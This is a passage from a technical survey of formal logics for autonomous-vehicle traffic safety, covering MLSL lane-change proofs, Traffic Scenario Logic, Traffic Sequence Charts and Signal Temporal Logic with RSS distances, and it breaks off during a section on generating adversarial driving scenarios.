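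Hilscher and colleagues then use induction on the number of changes since the first snapshot. Suppose that the snapshot is safe after k changes. The next change can be one of the following:

- Time passes or a car changes its acceleration. The snapshot stays safe because of the distance controllers.
- A car makes a claim, withdraws one, or gives up a lane. This adds no reserved space, so it can't make two reservations overlap.
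- A car turns its claim into a reservation. This is the only dangerous case.

Let E be the car that makes the reservation. Its controller allows this only if E's claim overlaps with no other car's reservation, and by the induction hypothesis E's existing reservation doesn't either. Because "somewhere" can be split over "or", the two facts combine into

¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨(cl(ego) ∨ re(ego)) ∧ re(c)⟩

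where ∃ means "there is". Immediately after the change, E's reservation covers exactly the space that E had reserved or claimed before, a fact that Hilscher and colleagues call the Reservation Lemma. So E's new reservation overlaps with no other. The argument compares E with one other car at a time, and it works for any car in the place of E, so the total number of cars doesn't matter.

The assumption about distance controllers rules out every rear-end collision. In the snapshot, E drives 3 units per time unit faster than A, and the gap between their envelopes is 1. At constant speed, the envelopes would overlap after a third of a time unit. The proof assumes that E brakes before then. Showing that a real car can do so requires a model of its brakes and engine, which MLSL deliberately leaves out.

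The assumption that every car follows the protocol is even harder to meet on a public road. MLSL cannot represent a driver who swerves into the next lane without signalling, because a car without a claim has nothing to turn into a new reservation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a motorway with even one such driver. Bischopink (2019), in *Synthesising Monitors for Autonomous Traffic*, proposes deriving monitors from formulas in an extended MLSL and using them to restrict what cars may do. That would help enforce the rules, but only in cars that have a monitor.

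### Unknown braking distances

The controller described so far needs the braking distance of every nearby car. Hilscher and colleagues also consider controllers that have their own car's envelope but can detect only the bodies of other cars. A car ahead is no problem, because its envelope begins at its visible rear, but a car behind is dangerous because its envelope extends past its visible front by an unknown braking distance.

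Suppose B's body is 4 units long and E's view extends far enough back to include B. E perceives B as occupying 3.5 to 7.5, well behind the start of E's own claim at 14, so pc(B) is now false. But B needs the road up to 15 to stop, and E would move into that space.

E therefore has to ask for help. It broadcasts a request, and a car can act as helper if it is behind E in the target lane and isn't itself changing lanes. From its own view, the potential helper evaluates

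⟨re(ego) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(E)⟩

Here *ego* is B, which has access to its full envelope. B's reservation reaches 15 and E's claim starts at 14, so there is no free space between them and B does not approve the lane change. E detects a car behind its claim but gets no approval, so it withdraws the claim when its waiting time ends. If B were 2 units further back, its envelope would end at 13. B would then answer "yes", and E could change lanes. Until E had finished, B would stay in its lane and refuse requests from other cars, so that no third car could enter the gap.

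If there is no car behind E in the target lane, E can change lanes without a helper. This is safe only if E's view extends at least as far back as the longest possible envelope. The controller's safety proof includes this condition as a fourth assumption.

In *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL*, Linker checked such arguments with the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. Linker states two constraints on the cars instead of modelling the controllers as automata. Cars whose reservations don't overlap must keep them from overlapping as they drive, and a car must not make a reservation while it has a potential collision. Assuming perfect sensors, the proof that these constraints guarantee safety is about 200 lines long.

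The same theorem can also be proved in Isabelle for sensors that detect only the bodies of other cars, but it is misleading in that case. If E moved in front of B, E's sensors would detect no overlap, although B's would. In the proof files, *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2017), Linker names the theorem "safety-flawed" and proves that a counterexample of this kind exists.

To repair it, Linker uses an operator @c that makes car c the owner of the view. HSTL's @ jumps to another cell, but here the lanes and the interval stay the same, and only the perceived lengths change. The new safety condition is

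∀e: @e safe(e)

where safe(e) means that e's reservation overlaps with no other. Every car must find its own reservation clear using its own sensors, which is enough because each car knows its own envelope. The rule for lane changes becomes stricter too, since a car may not make a reservation if it or the other car perceives a potential collision. It can only obey this rule if cars exchange information, as they do with a helper. Keeping a distance still requires no communication.

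Isabelle rules out errors in the proof's reasoning, but it doesn't check whether the assumptions are true. The theorem assumes that all cars obey the two constraints and that their sensors never fail or make measurement errors. Linker's files were still in a March 2025 release of Isabelle's proof archive.

### Measured lengths and undecidability

An early version of MLSL could also measure lengths. Hilscher and colleagues were surprised to find that they never needed this in their controllers or proofs, because only the assumptions depend on actual distances. Linker and Hilscher restored length measurement in an extended logic, EMLSL, where ℓ is the length of a view and ω its number of lanes. For example, ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ = 1) ⌢ re(A)⟩ is true in the snapshot.

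EMLSL also has operators for the changes between snapshots. □_r(c) φ means that φ is true after car c turns its claim into a reservation, and □_τ φ means that φ is true after any period of driving. The Reservation Lemma can then be written as a formula, which Linker and Hilscher prove within the logic:

□_r(c) re(c) ↔ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))

On the piece of lane 1 from 14 to 27, cl(E) is true, so □_r(E) re(E) is also true. This formula does not stop E from making the reservation and overlapping with B, so the controller must prevent that.

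The assumption about distance control also becomes a formula. For any two different cars c and d,

¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩ → □_τ ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

A "period of driving" must include changes in acceleration. If all cars kept a constant speed, E would always run into A's envelope, and no car could safely follow a slower one.

Linker and Hilscher prove that no program can decide, for every formula of the spatial part of EMLSL, whether some snapshot satisfies it. They show that such a program could predict whether any two-counter machine will halt, which is known to be impossible. A two-counter machine is a simple computer with a finite set of states and two counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter or subtracts one, then selects the next state.

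The trick is to lay out the machine's whole run along the road in a single snapshot. Each step of the run takes up five stretches of equal length k. If the machine is in state 1 and its counters are at 2 and 0, lane 1 contains:

| Stretch | Contents |
|---|---|
| First | A claim, a reservation and another claim, which mark the start |
| Second | Two reservations with free space around them, for the first counter |
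| Third | A claim, to separate the counters |
| Fourth | Free space, for the second counter |
| Fifth | A claim, to mark the end |

The lane encodes the machine's state, and the number of reservations encodes the value of a counter. If the next instruction adds one to the first counter and moves to state 2, a formula requires the next five stretches to repeat the pattern in lane 2 with three reservations. Other formulas fix the starting values and require the final state to appear somewhere. Some snapshot satisfies all these formulas if and only if the machine halts.

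The cars in this construction don't behave like traffic, and the road has to be long enough for the whole run. But the result means that no program can decide every question in the logic. According to Linker and Hilscher, a single lane is enough for the construction if formulas can measure length. A program can still evaluate a formula on a given snapshot, and people can prove particular theorems, as Linker did with Isabelle.

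### A safe controller that gets stuck

Cars that never change lanes or never move satisfy the safety theorem. In *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, Schwammberger (2018) used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, to test whether the lane-change controller ever lets a car change lanes. This is a question of *liveness*, the requirement that something good eventually happens.

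The test had four lanes and three cars, all driving at the same constant speed, so that no distance controller was necessary:

| Car | Lane | Occupied stretch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 to 15 |
| B | 0 | 12 to 17 |
| E | 3 | 40 to 45 |

A and B can each move into lane 1, but not at the same time, because they would overlap. E has nothing beside it, so it should always be able to change lanes.

UPPAAL confirmed in under four seconds that the reservations never overlap, but it also found a run in which no car ever changes lanes. A and B claim lane 1, detect the conflict, withdraw their claims and claim it again, infinitely often. No time passes during this loop, so E never gets to act either.

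Schwammberger's first repair makes a car wait for a fixed time between making a claim and checking it. Time then has to pass, and at least one car changes lanes in every run, but A and B could still block each other forever. The second repair adds a state in which a car waits between one and four time units after a failed attempt. With both repairs, UPPAAL verified that A and B each change lanes eventually. The second repair probably works because the first car to withdraw has to wait, which gives the other a chance to complete its reservation.

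The controller still isn't fair, since one car may get its turn far more often than another. Neurohr and colleagues cite a separate verification of fair controllers for intersections.

Unlike the induction, which covers any number of cars, Schwammberger's results cover particular arrangements of a few. Extra lanes added little to the checking time, and the method worked with 16. But adding a fourth car raised the time to check one of the liveness properties from 2.7 to 1,025 seconds, and with a fifth, UPPAAL didn't finish within a day.

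### Oncoming traffic, crossings and junction rules

*Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads* (Hilscher, Linker and Olderog, 2013) extends the approach to two-way traffic. This extension does require length measurement, along with more detailed sensor functions.

At a crossing, HSTL would need different operators for "ahead" before and after a turn. Schwammberger and Alves (2021) explain in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* that Urban MLSL straightens the route instead. It divides the crossing into segments, which cars claim and reserve like stretches of a lane. In one example, a car turning right drives from lane 6 through crossing segments c₃, c₂ and c₁ into lane 1. Its view joins these five pieces into one straight virtual lane, so the horizontal chop still works around the corner.

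With an atom *cs* for "crossing segment", the formula for a crossing ahead is

⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ cs⟩

In front of E there is a free stretch of road shorter than d, and then a crossing.

Schwammberger and Alves use this logic to express three rules of the UK Highway Code, including rule 170, under which drivers should not cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. An earlier version in LTL used "safe gap" as a label without defining it. The spatial logic defines it as a free stretch of the crossing in front of the ego vehicle, at least as long as the vehicle itself. The order of events is still specified outside the logic, in timed automata that use the formulas as conditions.

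These rules also concern people who don't run the protocol. Schwammberger and Alves therefore add a formula ru(c) for space that a human-driven car or a cyclist has reserved, and restrict re(c) to autonomous vehicles. They state that the potential-collision check applies to human road users too. But the check contains only re(c) and cl(c), so under the new definitions it misses a cyclist who is already on the crossing and has no claim. Adding ru(c) solves this:

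c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c) ∨ ru(c))⟩

Pedestrians appear as points on the road, with no length and no movement. The ego vehicle has to give way if a pedestrian is less than d ahead:

⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩

where ob(Ped) means "there is a pedestrian here". This formula requires free road between E's reservation and the pedestrian. If someone steps out *within* the reservation, which in MLSL includes the braking distance, there is no such free road and the formula is false, just when braking is most urgent. The condition for giving way should therefore also include the case ⟨re(E) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩, which is true because any part of a reservation satisfies re(E).

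## Vehicles placed relative to one another

In an MLSL snapshot, every car has a numerical position along the road, although most formulas concern only which stretches overlap. In *Traffic Scenario Logic*, Wang, Xu and Ji (2024) replace these numbers with the lanes each vehicle occupies and its relation to every other vehicle (*ahead*, *cover* or *behind*). They had previously used road grids, and their program produced vast numbers of scenarios that differed only in which cell a vehicle occupied at some moment. In their new logic, TSL, these count as one scenario if the lanes and relations change in the same order.

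### Ahead, cover and behind

Let rear(c) and front(c) be the positions of the two ends of vehicle c, measured along the road in the direction of travel. Two vehicles on the same road always have exactly one of these relations:

| Relation of c₁ to c₂ | Condition |
|---|---|
| ahead | rear(c₁) > front(c₂) |
| cover | rear(c₁) ≤ front(c₂) and front(c₁) ≥ rear(c₂) |
| behind | front(c₁) < rear(c₂) |

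If c₁ occupies the road from 10 to 15 metres and c₂ from 14 to 19, each covers the other, whether they are partly side by side in different lanes or have collided in the same lane. The relations ignore lanes, so a car can be ahead of another that is three lanes away.

A scene in TSL lists only the lanes of every vehicle and the relation of every pair. The basic formulas for a highway are these:

| Formula | Meaning in the current scene |
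|---|---|
| on(c, l) | Vehicle c occupies lane l, perhaps together with another lane |
| left(l₁, l₂) | Lane l₁ is directly to the left of lane l₂ |
| lonr(c₁, c₂, d) | c₁ has the relation d to c₂ |
| 𝔽 | This is the last scene |

TSL combines them with equality, "not", "implies", "next" (○), "always" (□) and "for all" (∀), which ranges over vehicles, lanes and relations. TSL has no "until" operator, but nested "eventually" operators (◇) can express the order of events. For example, ◇(lonr(c₁, c₂, cover) ∧ ◇lonr(c₁, c₂, ahead)) means that c₁ is level with c₂ at some point and ahead of it later.

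The operator ○ moves to the next scene. Scenes have no fixed duration, so one may last half a second and the next ten minutes, because nothing changes in TSL while the vehicles keep their lanes and order. Wang and colleagues compare scenes to keyframes. Two successive scenes may be identical, so ○ doesn't guarantee that anything has changed.

### Rules for possible scenarios

Without further rules, a scene could have a van ahead of a truck and the truck ahead of the van. TSL has seven physics rules to exclude such cases:

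- If c₁ is ahead of c₂, then c₂ is behind c₁, and the reverse. If c₁ covers c₂, then c₂ covers c₁.
- If c₁ is ahead of c₂ and c₂ is ahead of c₃, then c₁ is ahead of c₃. The same goes for "behind".
- It can't be that c₁ is ahead of c₂, c₂ covers c₃, and c₃ is ahead of c₁.
- Relations change continuously, so a vehicle can't go from behind to ahead, or from ahead to behind, without a scene of cover in between.
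- If a vehicle occupies several lanes, they are adjacent.
- Every vehicle occupies at least one lane.
- A vehicle can add or drop only one lane per step.

Under two traffic rules, no vehicle may occupy three or more lanes at once, and two vehicles in the same lane may not cover each other. The second rule also excludes rear-end collisions, so generated scenarios never include a crash within a lane.

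The third physics rule is redundant. If c₃ is ahead of c₁ and c₁ is ahead of c₂, the second rule already implies that c₃ is ahead of c₂, so c₂ and c₃ can't cover each other.

However, none of the published rules relates more than three vehicles, so they fail to exclude an impossible scene with four. In this scene, a is ahead of b in the left lane, c is ahead of d in the right lane, and a and b each cover both c and d. Then a and b would both have to span the gap between c and d, so they would overlap, and a could not be ahead of b. Wang and colleagues' first principle is not to miss any possibility, so for them an extra impossible scenario is less harmful than a missing one.

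With ● for weak next, half of the continuity rule is

□∀c₁∀c₂ (lonr(c₁, c₂, ahead) → ●(lonr(c₁, c₂, ahead) ∨ lonr(c₁, c₂, cover)))

and the other half has "behind" in place of "ahead". Wang and colleagues use ordinary next and write "𝔽 ∨" in front of the □ to make an exception for the last scene. But in that position, 𝔽 exempts only scenarios that consist of a single scene. In any longer one, the rule would fail if one vehicle were ahead of another at the end. Their program must apply the exception inside the □, because it does generate scenarios that end this way.

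### Why overtaking needs a lane change

Suppose that c₁ and c₂ are both in the right lane of a two-lane highway, with c₁ behind. The rules force one of them to change lanes before c₁ can get ahead:

1. Relations change continuously, so there must be a scene in which the cars cover each other.
2. In that scene they can't share a lane, so one must be entirely in the left lane and the other entirely in the right.
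3. A car can add or drop only one lane per step, so it needs two steps to change lanes. It first occupies both lanes and then only the left one.
4. While it occupies both, it still shares the right lane with the other car, so they can't cover each other yet.

Cover is therefore possible in the third scene at the earliest. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with Telingo, a solver for answer set programming, in which the user supplies facts and constraints and the solver lists all solutions. They set the end condition that c₂ is no longer ahead of c₁. The shortest solutions have three scenes, and there are four of them. The first scene is the starting position, and the other two are as follows:

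| Second scene: c₁ | Second scene: c₂ | Third scene: c₁ | Third scene: c₂ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both lanes | right | left | right | c₁ changes lanes to pass |
| both lanes | both lanes | left | right | Both start to change lanes, and c₂ gives up |
| both lanes | both lanes | right | left | Both start to change lanes, and c₁ gives up |
| right | both lanes | right | left | c₂ makes way for c₁ |

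All four scenarios end with the cars side by side, which meets the end condition. As in the HSTL tests, no car completes an overtaking. c₁ needs a fourth scene to get ahead. The rules then allow 16 scenarios, because each car can either stay in its lane or start to move into the other lane in that scene.

In the last two rows, c₁ passes on the right. TSL has no rule against this, but users can add rules to match local law. Wang and colleagues try a rule that keeps bicycles in the rightmost lane. If c₂ is a bicycle, only the scenario in the first row remains.

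The rules also prevent the exchanges that HSTL's formula for collision freedom misses. Two cars in one lane can't trade places without covering each other, and two cars side by side can't swap lanes without sharing a lane on the way.

### Crossings, junctions and oncoming traffic

On urban roads, TSL also relates vehicles to fixed points. The formula lonpr(c, p, d) gives vehicle c's relation to point p. This relation is "behind" before the vehicle reaches the point, "cover" while the vehicle is on it, and "ahead" afterwards. It can change only in that order, or to "none" when the vehicle is on another road. Only one vehicle may cover a point at a time.

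There are three kinds of points:

- At an *intersection point*, two lanes cross, but vehicles can't turn from one into the other.
- At a *connection point*, lanes meet at their ends, and a vehicle continues into one of the successor lanes.
- The two *endpoints of an overlap* mark a strip of road that two lanes share in opposite directions. When two vehicles approach each other on the strip, their relation can change only one way, so they can't meet twice.

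This information can come from OpenDRIVE, a standard format for detailed road maps. Wang and colleagues go through the ways two lanes can be related to argue that every structured two-dimensional OpenDRIVE network can be represented in TSL. Their T-junction has twelve lanes, six connection points and three intersection points. The TSL version records which points lie on which lane and in what order, but not the distances between them.

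They generated scenarios for several layouts:

| Situation | Scenarios | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass the same intersection point | 2 | Which car goes first |
| One vehicle passes two intersection points | 2 | A long truck can cover both points at once, while a short car fits between them |
| A car overtakes another on a road with an oncoming car | 2 | It overtakes before or after the oncoming car has passed |
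| A car turns left across the path of an oncoming car at the T-junction | 64 | Who goes first, and which points each vehicle covers at the same time |

The left-turn scenarios have nine scenes each. Many of them differ only because the solver has no information about whether a vehicle is longer than the distance between two points. Adding it reduces the number to 16.

In the example with oncoming traffic, the car ahead and the oncoming car stay in their lanes. The solver returns "overtake first" as an option no matter how close the oncoming car is, because TSL does not represent that car's distance or speed.

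The solver can also help a vehicle decide what to do. Wang and colleagues put the ego vehicle behind two cars driving side by side and blocking both lanes. With no restrictions on those cars, there were 31 ways to get past, many of them unlikely. If both cars kept their places, there was no way past. But the ego vehicle might predict from a turn signal and a difference in speed that the left car will pull ahead and move right. With that prediction as an extra constraint, the solver found three scenarios that differed slightly in the timing of the lane changes.

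### From scenes to simulation

Because a simulator needs actual positions and speeds, Wang and colleagues translate TSL scenarios into OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard language for driving scenarios. Each scene becomes a block in which all vehicles drive at the same time, and the blocks run one after another. "Behind" becomes a distance variable that must be greater than zero. "Cover" becomes two conditions, that the car is not behind the other by more than zero and not ahead of it by more than zero. The translation doesn't fix exact distances, so each TSL scenario stands for infinitely many drives, and a search program can look for dangerous ones.

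Wang and colleagues deliberately left out speeds and distances because numerical methods handle them better than logic does, so TSL can't express a safe following distance. In TSL, a car one metre behind another has the same relation to it as a car 100 metres behind. TSL also has no pedestrians. Wang and colleagues plan to add them, and they leave verifying a vehicle's control commands to future work.

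### Traffic Sequence Charts

Traffic Sequence Charts, which date from 2017, also place vehicles relative to one another, but users draw the relations instead of writing them as formulas. According to Neurohr and colleagues, the charts were inspired by Visual Logic, a notation that engineers and traffic psychologists could use to discuss scenarios together. Unlike MLSL, the charts account for vehicle dynamics.

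The basic unit is a picture of the road with symbols for vehicles, lanes and other objects. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff et al., 2026) describes a chart in which a green car is to the left of the white ego vehicle. This means that the green car's largest x-coordinate is smaller than the ego vehicle's smallest, which is TSL's condition for "behind". Drawing the cars further apart doesn't change the chart's meaning. A distance is specified by adding a line with a label such as "≥ 50 m".

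A picture can easily be more restrictive than its author intended. In an example from Becker (2025), *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, a picture of two cars drawn exactly side by side matches a scene only if their fronts and rears are exactly aligned. A dashed "somewhere" box relaxes this, since an object can be anywhere inside it. A "nowhere" box means that the area contains no such object. It is often necessary because a 50-metre distance line doesn't imply that the road in between is empty.

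A chart combines pictures in time. Its formal meaning is a condition on an interval from b to e:

| Part of the chart | Condition |
|---|---|
| A single picture | b < e, and the picture matches at every moment from b up to but excluding e |
| A followed by B | For some moment m, A holds from b to m and B from m to e |
| A and B in parallel | Both hold from b to e |
| A choice of A or B | At least one holds from b to e |
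| An hourglass pair around A, labelled "≤ 5 s" | A holds from b to e, and e − b is at most 5 seconds |

The second row divides a period of time in the way MLSL's horizontal chop divides a stretch of road. A separate list, the *bulletin board*, contains the objects that keep the same identity throughout the chart. A black car that isn't on the list may be a different car in each picture.

Some charts only describe scenarios. A chart that states a requirement has three parts, a history H, a future F and a consequence C, and means

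∀b, m, e: (H(b, m) ∧ F(m, e)) → C(m, e)

Whenever the history has held up to the present moment and the future holds from then on, the consequence must hold alongside the future. In Becker's overtaking chart, the history is that the ego vehicle is in the right lane, less than 50 metres behind a slower car. The future is that the slower car stays in its lane and doesn't accelerate for at least 40 seconds. The consequence is that the ego vehicle moves left, speeds up until it is at least 20 km/h faster than the other car, passes it, and returns to the right lane once it is at least 50 metres ahead.

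The future part protects the ego vehicle from blame for events it can't influence. If the other car speeds up after 20 seconds, the requirement doesn't apply. The controller can't predict this, so it has to begin overtaking.

A chart can show a car approaching an obstacle until they touch. But because the intervals are half-open, a chart in which the car starts out touching the obstacle and then has a gap in front of it is unsatisfiable. The gap would have to be zero at every moment before m and positive at m, which is impossible if it changes continuously. Becker suggests requiring a picture to match *almost* everywhere in its interval instead.

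### Checking charts and generating drives

Becker's program checks whether charts contradict themselves or one another. In the first case study, a student employee with little experience drew eight German overtaking rules as charts. Six of the charts contained a jump between two successive pictures. TSL would exclude such jumps by rule, whereas someone drawing a chart has to include every intermediate picture. Once the jumps were removed, the program found no further contradictions.

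For a larger study, two students independently drew charts for 23 requirements from UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping systems. One set had three self-contradictory charts, 46 conflicting pairs and ten conflicting triples. Some conflicts were real mistakes. For example, one chart listed minimum distances for different speeds but left out standstill, so it conflicted with a chart that required the vehicle to stop. Others were false alarms, in which one chart switched the system off and another applied only while it was on. Becker attributes the false alarms to a gap in the definition of consistency.

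The charts can also be used to generate test drives. The TSC2CARLA toolchain translates a chart into constraints on positions, speeds and accelerations, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them. Putze and colleagues generated 500 drives per chart and compared how varied they were. For a chart with a cyclist crossing behind parked cars, they had to limit the road to 150 metres because many drives were otherwise mostly uneventful.

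In a left-turn scenario, restarting the solver with a new random seed each time produced the most varied drives but took more than four days of computing. One of the alternatives took about seven hours.

In another chart, two cars overtake each other in turn. TSL would allow this scenario regardless of how long it takes. Putze and colleagues found no solution within eight seconds, which they attribute to the limits on speed and acceleration. They also found none within 24 seconds when the solver used three-second steps, although shorter steps gave solutions. A search may therefore fail simply because the steps are too long.

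## Distances and seconds in Signal Temporal Logic

Traffic Sequence Charts add metres and seconds to pictures as labels, whereas Signal Temporal Logic (STL) formulas include them directly. STL has no spatial operators. Its atomic propositions are predicates that compare a measured quantity with a threshold. For example, *gap* > 15 is true when the distance to the vehicle ahead is more than 15 metres. "The other vehicle is in front" becomes a comparison of two coordinates, front(SV) ≤ rear(POV), both measured along the road. TSL defines "behind" in nearly the same way but then discards the numbers, which an STL formula can keep using.

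### Timed operators and robustness

STL's temporal operators can carry a time interval, counted from the current moment. □[2,3] (*speed* > 5) is true if the speed stays above 5 m/s between two and three seconds from now. ◇[0,4] φ means φ is true at some moment within the next four seconds, and φ U[0,4] ψ means ψ becomes true within four seconds and φ is true until then. An operator without an interval covers the rest of the trace. STL has no "next" operator because time may be continuous.

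Because predicates compare numbers, a formula can have a margin as well as a truth value. This margin is its *robustness*. It is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f > c | f − c |
| ¬φ | The robustness of φ with the opposite sign |
| φ ∧ ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | The larger of the two values |
| □[a,b] φ | The smallest value of φ in the interval |
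| ◇[a,b] φ | The largest value of φ in the interval |

Here is an invented gap signal with one measurement per second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in metres | 30 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 22 |
| Robustness of *gap* > 15 | 15 | 9 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 |

The robustness of □[0,5] (*gap* > 15) is the smallest number in the last row, −1, so the drive breaks the rule by one metre. A more lenient rule lets the gap fall below 15 metres as long as it recovers within two seconds:

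□[0,3] ◇[0,2] (*gap* > 15)

At seconds 0 to 3, the best values within the following two seconds are 15, 9, 3 and 7. The smallest is 3, so the drive satisfies the lenient rule with three metres to spare.

Robustness reflects only the worst moment, so a driver who stays 14 metres behind for all five seconds also scores −1 on the strict rule. Robustness also depends on units when a formula mixes quantities. Suppose a driver has 3 metres to spare on the gap and 1 m/s to spare on the speed limit. The robustness of the conjunction is 1, set by the speed. In km/h the speed margin is 3.6, so the robustness is 3, set by the gap. The sign is the same either way, but a program trying to raise the robustness would begin with the speed in the first case and the gap in the second. Zeng and colleagues therefore divide each predicate by a typical value for it.

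Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ on whether φ must still be true at the moment ψ becomes true. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, require this, so "outside the lane until inside the lane" can never be true. Zeng and colleagues require φ only up to that moment, so they can use this kind of formula for a car that changes lanes.

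### How a cut-in is assembled

*Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) uses STL to write contracts that prevent collisions if every traffic participant follows them. MLSL's safety theorem depends on the same condition. Rules of this kind mostly use the operator "always". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) describes dangerous events instead, so its formulas mostly use "eventually" and "until".

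ISO 34502 is an international standard for testing automated driving systems. For motorways it lists 24 scenarios in which other traffic endangers the ego vehicle. They combine three kinds of road (main roadway, merge zone and departure zone), two behaviours of the ego vehicle (keeping or changing its lane) and four behaviours of the other vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating). Reimann and colleagues build all 24 formulas from one template. On the main roadway, a cut-in in front of an ego vehicle that keeps its lane is

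*initSafe* ∧ *mainRoad* ∧ (*laneKeep* U *danger*) ∧ *cutIn*

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| *initSafe* | □[0,minSafe] ¬*rssViolation* |
| *mainRoad* | Both vehicles are on the main roadway |
| *laneKeep* | The ego vehicle is in lane L |
| *danger* | □[0,minDanger] *rssViolation* |
| *cutIn* | ¬*sameLane* ∧ ◇(*danger* ∧ ◇[0,minDanger] (*sameLane* ∧ *aheadOf*)) |

The proposition *rssViolation* means the vehicles are too close, both along the road and sideways, while *sameLane* means both are in L and *aheadOf* means the other vehicle is in front. The last row therefore describes a vehicle that starts outside the ego vehicle's lane and later endangers the ego vehicle. It is in the lane and in front of the ego vehicle at that moment or at most minDanger seconds later.

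Early versions of the formulas by Reimann and colleagues lacked *initSafe*. "Until" is true immediately if its second part is already true, so a recording that began with two cars too close together satisfied most of the formulas, whatever happened next.

Lane L has to come from outside the formula because STL has no counterpart to HSTL's ↓ operator, which can name the ego vehicle's current lane so that the formula can refer to it later. Reimann and colleagues give each formula the starting lane as an input, and suggest extending STL so that it can store values.

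### The RSS distance

Everything in this template depends on what counts as too close. Reimann and colleagues take the definition from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a framework of rules for safe driving. Its safe distance covers a bad case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and only then brakes, at a comfortable rate. The distance is

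d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its comfortable braking rate, and B is the front car's hardest braking rate. Reimann and colleagues set t to 0.6 seconds, a to 5 m/s², b to 6 m/s² and B to 8 m/s².

If both cars drive at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the four terms give

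16.7 + 0.9 + 78.9 − 48.2 = 48.3 metres

This is close to the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, and Reimann and colleagues chose b to match it. If the car ahead drives at only 80 km/h, the distance grows to 65.6 metres. If it is standing still, the last term is zero and the distance is 96.5 metres. MLSL's safety envelope always allows for a stationary car ahead.

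The result depends heavily on what counts as comfortable braking. With 4 m/s² instead of 6, the distance at 100 km/h would be 87.8 metres, and much ordinary traffic would count as dangerous.

A similar formula gives the sideways distance. With Reimann and colleagues' values, two cars need 1.1 metres between their sides if both drive perfectly straight, and 2.6 metres if one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s. A car changing lanes can therefore become a danger before it crosses the line.

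### Dangerous encounters in recorded traffic

Reimann and colleagues tested seven of their formulas on highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways. The collection has no merge or departure zones, which ruled out 16 formulas, and their program couldn't handle the one scenario with three vehicles. They found 32,398 encounters in which two cars were safe for at least 0.6 seconds before violating the RSS distance.

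| Version of the formulas | Encounters that match at least one formula |
|---|---|
| Close reading of the standard | 74.2% |
| Braking or speeding up also counts, even without a speed difference | 93.5% |
| Looser conditions on relative position as well | 96.1% |

The close reading missed many encounters because the standard describes acceleration and deceleration in terms of relative speed. A car that brakes in front of the ego vehicle doesn't count as decelerating if it is still the faster of the two.

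These percentages measure how well the formulas cover RSS violations, because Reimann and colleagues used RSS violations to select the encounters. They also report that every match was a real disturbance, but this is true by definition because each formula contains the selection condition. Neither result shows whether a human driver would have called the encounters dangerous.

The formulas also overlap. A slightly slower car that cuts in can match both the cut-in formula and the deceleration formula, so a match doesn't identify the type of event.

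The choice of danger measure can greatly change the number of events found. Reimann and colleagues cite earlier work on the same recordings that used one definition of a cut-in with two measures of danger. It found 144 cut-ins with less than four seconds to a collision, and 7,219 in which the ego vehicle was less than two seconds behind. The extended formula from Reimann and colleagues finds 9,364, partly because it also counts cars that pull in dangerously behind the ego vehicle.

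### Scenarios with an attacker

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues published a system that uses STL to create traffic events rather than find them in recordings. It starts with a *seed*, an ordinary five-second traffic scene from a generative model or a motion planner, and changes the vehicles' paths as little as possible until the scene satisfies an STL specification. A language model drafts that specification from a plain-English description.

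All specifications use one library of predicates, with distances in metres:

| Predicate | Value |
|---|---|
| gap_lon(i, j; L) | Distance along lane L from the front of i to the rear of j |
| lat_off(i; L) | Distance of i from the centre line of L |
| lat_sep(i, j; L) | Sideways distance between i and j, measured across L |
| speed(i), acc(i) | Speed and acceleration of i |
| rss_margin(i, j; L, a) | gap_lon minus a simplified RSS distance, if i brakes at rate a |
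| box_sep(i, j) | Distance between the outlines of i and j, negative if they overlap |
| road_margin(i; L) | Distance from i's outline to the edge of the road around L |

The arguments i and j are roles. The *attacker* (att) is the vehicle that creates the danger, *ego* is the ego vehicle, and *others* are vehicles that keep to their seed paths. Lanes are also identified by role, as in lane(ego), so the same specification works on any map. "The attacker is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane" is expressed as a positive gap_lon(ego, att; lane(ego)) and a small lat_off(att; lane(ego)).

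Every clause has one *owner*, the role whose path it may change, and a list of roles that it may read. These are the main clauses for a lead vehicle that brakes suddenly, without some technical conditions:

| Clause | Owner | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| *brake* | attacker | ◇[0.8,2] □[0,1] (acc(att) < −3.5) ∧ ◇[2.4,5] (box_sep(ego, att) < 0) |
| *observe* | attacker | acc(att) < −2, for 0.4 seconds |
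| *ego_clear* | ego | □[t₀+0.6,5] (gap_lon(ego, att; lane(ego)) > 0.5 ∧ box_sep(ego, att) > 0.05) |

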